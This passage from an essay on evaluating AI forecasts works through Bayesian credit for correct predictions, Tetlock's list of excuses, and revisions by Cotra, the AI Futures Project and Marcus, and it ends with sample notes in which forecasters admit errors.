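Now suppose that one of the 100 can predict tosses with 90% accuracy. Her chance of getting all five right is 59%, while about three of the others will do it by luck. Someone with a perfect record therefore has only about a 16% chance of being the skilled one. If the record is still perfect after ten tosses, that chance rises to 78%. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) describes a similar problem with failures: when a general expects to win a battle and loses, it is hard to know whether he judged badly or was unlucky. The remedy for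 both problems is to look at many judgments together.

One success is still some evidence. If one forecaster gave 60% to an event that happened and another gave it 10%, the result favors the first by a factor of 6. Someone who had trusted them equally on that kind of question should now give the first forecaster's view an 86% chance of being better. But suppose she was one of many little-known forecasters, and people noticed her only because she was right. If they would have given her view a twentieth of the other's weight beforehand, her chance rises to only 23%.

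### Where the credit stops

The factor of 6 also applies only to similar questions. Predicting that AI will get much better is different from predicting that it will transform the world, and Hanania thinks only the first prediction has clearly come true.

Suppose an optimist gave a 90% chance that AI would be much better by now, and a 50% chance that such an AI would transform the economy within five years. A sceptic gave 30% and 10%. If transformation requires much better AI, their overall forecasts of transformation were 45% and 3%. AI then gets much better, a result to which the optimist had given three times the sceptic's probability. The overall forecasts rise to 50% and 10%. The sceptic's more than triples while the optimist's rises only slightly, but they are still 40 points apart. Nothing has yet tested their estimates of whether much better AI would transform the economy, so a listener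 could reasonably agree with the optimist about the technology and the sceptic about the economy.

So far the sceptics have the better record on jobs. Futurism's *AI Expert Says It's Time to Stop Freaking Out About AI* reports Marcus's argument that AI isn't about to take many people's jobs. He cites Anthropic's own researchers, who found no systematic rise in unemployment since late 2022 among workers highly exposed to AI. But some sceptics expected little economic change because they thought AI would stay bad at difficult work. They have been right about jobs so far, but their reason for expecting this to continue no longer holds.

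### Excuses that are sometimes true

From the 1980s on, Tetlock collected forecasts from experts on politics and went back to them when the results were in. Most of those who had been wrong barely changed their minds. His 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* lists seven defences they used. CXO Advisory, a site that reviews research for investors, names three in its summary of the book: the timing was off, it nearly happened, and it was bad luck. Experts who had been more confident used more defences, and those who relied heavily on these defences tended not to lower their confidence. Tetlock added that any of the defences might be correct in a given case.

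A forecaster can reasonably say "only the timing was off" if the predicted wait gets shorter as time passes. In April 2024 Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025, which was twenty months away. In August 2026 he said it would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027, which was sixteen months away. The claims differ a little, but Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, fairly describes the second as the old forecast with a later date. In the twenty-eight months between the two forecasts, the predicted wait shrank by only four months.

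The doubters' version has no date. In *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic* (July 2024), Marcus wrote that generative AI "will soon flame out". Two years later, OpenAI and Anthropic passed $100 billion in combined annualised revenue. Anyone who thinks the collapse is only late should say what signs of it we should see by next summer. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* quotes Marcus's complaint that he has heard "next year" from AI developers for a quarter of a century. The complaint is fair, and it also applies to his own "soon".

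A forecaster who says a prediction "almost happened" needs a measurement close to the predicted threshold. Amodei has one for Anthropic, where AI wrote 70–90% of the code four months after his deadline for 90%, but not for code in general. Among the critics, Marcus argues in an interview with Hoffmann, in *Not on the Best Path*, that language models have reached "a point of diminishing returns". OpenAI's perplexity data, described earlier, suggest that the first stage of training nearly stalled for almost three years. That would support an "almost happened" defense of a forecast about that stage, but not of one about what AI can do, because companies found other ways to improve their models.

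Forecasts that barely come true are near misses too, but the people who made them seldom mention how close they came to being wrong. Google DeepMind's system won gold at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad with exactly the minimum score. With one point less it would have won silver, and those who had called gold unlikely would have seemed right.

A third defence is that the forecast's conditions weren't met. The AI Futures Project can use it if governments or companies deliberately slow AI down in 2027, since it stated that condition in advance. Marcus may have a similar defence about mathematics. He has long argued that neural networks need help from software that follows explicit rules, and Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step, is one example. If OpenAI's mathematical results depend heavily on Lean, they may fit his view well. But OpenAI hasn't explained how it produced them, as Marcus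 (2026) complains in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*, so neither he nor his opponents can claim the results as support yet.

An unexpected event excuses a wrong forecast only if the event falls outside the forecast's subject. A war that stopped chip exports from Taiwan would be a fair excuse for someone who had predicted fast growth in computing power, while the release of a surprisingly good model doesn't excuse someone who predicted slow progress. People who registered low FrontierMath forecasts in December 2024, days before OpenAI announced o3, were unlucky with the date, but new models were what they were trying to predict.

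Forecasters can fairly say that nobody could have known the outcome only if they said so when they made the forecast. Zvi has written that small changes in acceleration can move the dates of big AI milestones a great deal, and he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%. If none appears that year, he can point to both statements. The programmer Andrej Karpathy would find this defense harder to make. According to Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and said making them work would take another decade, but two months later he was calling them a powerful alien tool. To his credit, he doesn't seem to have made excuses.

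Some people defend a wrong forecast by saying the opposite error would have been worse. Forecasters who expect rapid progress say it is better to warn too early than too late. Marcus argues in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that early warnings did harm by giving AI companies free publicity and making governments want the technology. Each side believes its own error is the safer one, which could justify taking or refusing a precaution but doesn't make a wrong probability accurate.

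The last defence is that something unlikely happened. In the 2022 tournament, four AI results that superforecasters thought unlikely all occurred. However closely the four were linked, the chance of all of them occurring can't exceed the chance of the least likely one, the Olympiad gold, which the superforecasters put at 2.3%. Bad luck is therefore a possible explanation but a weak one. In other cases the defence is good. Cotra gave AI about an 80% chance of managing each of five tasks by the end of 2026, including playing Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old and planning a child's birthday party. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that AI will fail at least one is 67%, so a single failure wouldn't need explaining.

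### Cotra's two corrections

Cotra, who now works at METR, published those five forecasts on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, in January 2026. She first reviewed the forecasts she had registered in AI Digest's survey thirteen months earlier. Those had been too high for nearly every test except FrontierMath, and far too low for revenue: she predicted $17 billion, and the actual figure was $30.5 billion. People usually err in the other direction, underestimating test scores and overestimating real-world use, and she thinks she did too in earlier years.

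She also found an excuse and rejected it. The survey asked for December's revenue multiplied by twelve, which is much higher than the year's total when revenue is growing fast. She had misread it as asking for the total, which came very close to $17 billion for 2025, so she could easily have claimed to be right on the question she thought she was answering. But she realised that she must have made her forecast by multiplying the survey's starting figure, so the misreading hadn't affected it.

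Another explanation, that the survey's starting figure for revenue was too low, held up better. She had in effect predicted that revenue would grow by a factor of 3.8. Multiplying the better starting figure of $6.4 billion by 3.8 gives about $24 billion, which is too low by a factor of 1.3 instead of 1.8. So the survey's figure explains only part of the error, and the rest was hers.

In mid-January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted a 50% time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would be below 15 hours. On 5 March, Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) raised her 24-hour forecast to more than 100 hours. By then, METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. She didn't take that estimate literally, but the model had solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time, and ten months of the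 year remained.

That looks like a huge revision after one model. Most of it, though, comes from changing her mind about which of two known trends to follow. The record in January was 4.8 hours, for a model released about 400 days before the end of 2026:

4.8 hours × 2^(400/196) ≈ 20 hours

4.8 hours × 2^(400/89) ≈ 108 hours

The first line uses METR's doubling time since 2019, and the second uses its doubling time since 2024. In January she started from the slow trend and added a little. In March she moved to roughly where the fast trend leads. If she had published a separate probability for each trend, readers could have seen a moderate change in those probabilities instead of a fourfold jump in her forecast.

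The revision clearly states the old figure, the new one and the reason for the change. But the new figure is almost impossible to check, because METR doesn't trust its measurements above 16 hours, and Cotra doubted that her colleagues could build long enough tasks in time. The January forecast was about the longest horizon METR would report, so it might be scored as nearly right even though Cotra already considers it much too low.

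She had also given a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of the year. Other forecasters told her that this seemed high, and in March she wrote that 10% felt about right "again", which suggests that she had lowered her estimate in between. If she had dropped to 5%, returning to 10% would mean that the evidence since then had a likelihood ratio of about 2. Someone comparing only the two posts would think her estimate hadn't changed.

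### Later, then earlier

The AI Futures Project has revised its timelines in both directions. During 2025, its members pushed their dates for AGI back by several years. In spring 2026, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. In November, the forecasters moved their dates earlier again. Critics see these revisions as guessing, while supporters see them as a sign that the forecasters are paying attention.

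A large shift in dates doesn't settle the question, because a moderate change in probability can move the median by years, as in the earlier example about METR's report.

It is better to look at the probabilities, because there is a rule for how much they should move in total. If a forecaster's probability starts at p and ends at 0 or 1 when the question is settled, and she reacts to evidence correctly, the squares of all her changes should add up, on average, to

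p(1 − p)

If a forecast starts at 50%, the squares of its changes should add up to 0.25 on average by the time the question resolves. Changing it by 10 points every month for a year gives a total of 0.12, which leaves plenty of room for later changes. Changing it by 30 points every month, up and then down, gives 1.08. One question is not enough to judge a forecaster by, because the rule holds only on average, but a forecaster who reaches several times the expected total on most of her questions is reacting to noise.

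The direction of successive revisions also helps in judging a forecaster. If they tend to continue in the same direction, she is updating too slowly, because she could have made the whole move at once, and if they tend to reverse each other, she is overreacting. The AI Futures Project's main revisions moved its forecast later once and then earlier twice, but three revisions are too few to show either habit. Among forecasters in general, frequent small changes seem to be a good sign. A paper on the publication list of Tetlock (2020) is subtitled "incremental belief updaters are better forecasters".

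The reason a forecast moved also matters. For the spring revision, the group switched to a new version of METR's measure, added Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, and revised some of its own estimates. Only the new models were news about AI from that quarter. Suppose the median moves fifteen months earlier, but running the new models through the old method moves it only six. The other nine months then come from the forecasters correcting their own work. Those corrections would be a good reason to trust the new date over the old one, but they wouldn't mean that AI had suddenly sped up by the full fifteen months.

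By August the group had changed its method again and was giving most weight to how much AI speeds up coding. Lifland and colleagues think it is easier to say how much of this "uplift" would amount to an automated coder than how long a time horizon would, though they concede that uplift is harder to measure. They announced the change and their reasons before any result was due, which makes it less suspicious than switching to a less measurable quantity after a failed forecast. They also kept the time-horizon version on their website, so anyone can compare the two later. The group planned to publish updates every quarter, which makes it harder to report only flattering news.

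### Marcus, Schmidt and "pure fantasy"

In July 2025 Eric Schmidt made the forecast about mathematics that Marcus called "pure fantasy". A year later, Roytburg (2026) reported in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* that AI had solved another problem that people had worked on for generations. If Marcus meant that nothing like this would happen for many years, he was badly wrong.

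But Todd, who recalls the exchange, quotes only those two words from Marcus and none of Schmidt's forecast. Schmidt discusses superintelligence in a July 2025 interview, transcribed in the Singju Post's *Ex-Google CEO* (2025), so Marcus may have encountered his view of mathematics alongside much larger claims. "Fantasy" could refer to the mathematics, the date or the superintelligence. Neither man is on record with a probability. If Schmidt meant 50% and Marcus 2%, a correct forecast would favor Schmidt by a factor of 25, but if they meant 20% and 10%, it would favor him by a factor of only 2.

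Schmidt had been more specific in April 2025, when he said that people in the industry expected AI to match the best graduate students in mathematics within a year. That forecast about AI's abilities turned out to be about right. But he also made a forecast about jobs that turned out to be wrong. Straight Arrow News' *Former Google CEO predicts AI will replace most programmers in a year* reports that he said AI would replace most programmers in the same period. Anyone who cites the first forecast should also cite the second.

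Marcus's later comments mostly concern a different question, how far the system's abilities generalize. In October 2026 he wrote that OpenAI's new system might be a step toward AGI, or might be a clever use of Lean "with no generality whatsoever". In another post he said there was no evidence at all that success on easily checked mathematics carries over to everything else. He also asks, rightly, how often the system failed, because solving 300 problems out of 1,000 would be a very different achievement from solving 300 out of 100,000.

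Marcus mostly hasn't moved the goalposts here, though critics often accuse him of it. In February 2026, well before OpenAI announced its biggest results, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus mentioned correct solutions to open problems in mathematics in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* and denied that such successes prove general intelligence. He is applying the same test to AGI now. But if "fantasy" did refer to the mathematics, he should still say plainly that he was wrong about it, because a system has then done what he called fantasy, even if it fails 99.7% of the time.

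He has treated some of his other disagreements more carefully. He twice offered Musk a million-dollar bet on human-level AI and got no answer. At the end of 2024, he and the researcher Miles Brundage discussed ten sample challenges that let people check his view against what AI can do.

### Whether past errors matter

In November 2026, Zvi wrote that "past predictive failures are not what is important" and that what matters is what happens next. This is mostly good advice for the people he was writing for, who were deciding how to prepare for 2027. A minister with a week to decide on a precaution shouldn't spend it reviewing who said what in 2023.

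But she will have to rely on somebody's probabilities, and the record of past forecasts is one of the few ways to decide whose to use. Forecasters need that record too. Todd had written down numbers that turned out too low, and without them he would not have discovered that he had been forecasting a compromise between an old trend and a new one.

Memory is a poor guide to what people expected, because moods about AI change quickly. Wiblin describes how pessimistic people were about AI progress in October 2025, even though GPT-5 had been exactly on trend. Many thought agents wouldn't be useful without a fundamental advance, such as the ability to keep learning on the job. Early in 2026, after the mood had already reversed, he put out an explanation of why experts had moved their AGI dates later, which he calls perhaps the worst-timed thing he has ever published. As far as he can tell, agents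 became useful without progress on any of the supposed obstacles. Someone who doesn't look back at earlier predictions will miss that, and may believe just as readily in the next obstacle.

People who would learn the most from keeping a record of their predictions often have the least reason to do so. In a passage quoted by *Book review expert political judgment* (2019), Tetlock writes that comfortable pundits would have to be "exceptionally honest or masochistic" to let others test their predictions. He also expected partisans to set up fake rating systems for their own side. Marcus approvingly quotes the writer Casey Mock, who calls the forecasts of people worried about AI catastrophe "nearly without exception, wrong", but the passage doesn't list or count those forecasts. Yudkowsky, who is one of those people, thought the Olympiad gold medal was twice as likely as Christiano did. Enthusiasts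 who list only the times that somebody said "AI will never do X" are no more careful.

### What both sides owe afterwards

The first duty is to publish the forecast's original wording, with its date and a link to an archived copy, as Todd did for his March 2025 article. The reasons for and against the forecast should be included too. Nonrival's *Learning from forecasts that don't turn out well* points out that hindsight makes it easy to recall why a result was likely and hard to recall why it wasn't.

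The next step is to state the size of the update and the assumption that failed. "I've updated a lot" could mean 5 points or 50. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* does this well. It explains that two coding models greatly exceeded its author's expectations, and it limits the new forecast to programming tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. For those tasks, it predicts a 50% time horizon of years or even decades by the end of 2026, but a 90% horizon of more like hours or days. Readers can see which claim has changed and won't mistake it for a forecast about all programming.

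Forecasters and critics should also keep the old test until it has given its answer. They can add a better one, as long as they report both. Finally, they should name the opponent who was closer and say by how much. An optimist whose forecast failed might write:

> On 1 March I gave a 70% chance that an AI agent would score 80% on this test by 31 August. The best score was 64%. I had assumed that progress would continue at the winter's rate, but the rate fell by half. I now give a 45% chance that an agent will reach 80% by 28 February. Anna gave the August forecast a 25% chance, so she put 75% on the actual outcome, compared with my 30%. On questions like this one, her forecasts should now count 2.5 times as much relative to mine as they did before.

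A sceptic's note could be just as short:

> In July 2025 I gave a 3% chance that AI would solve an important open problem in mathematics by the end of 2026. Ben gave it 30%. Mathematicians have now checked such a solution. I had assumed that AI could solve only problems similar to ones it had seen, and in mathematics that was wrong. I have raised my probability for a comparable result in theoretical physics by the end of 2027 from 4% to 25%. I still give 5% to a large AI-driven fall in employment by the end of 2027, because the mathematics result doesn't test that.
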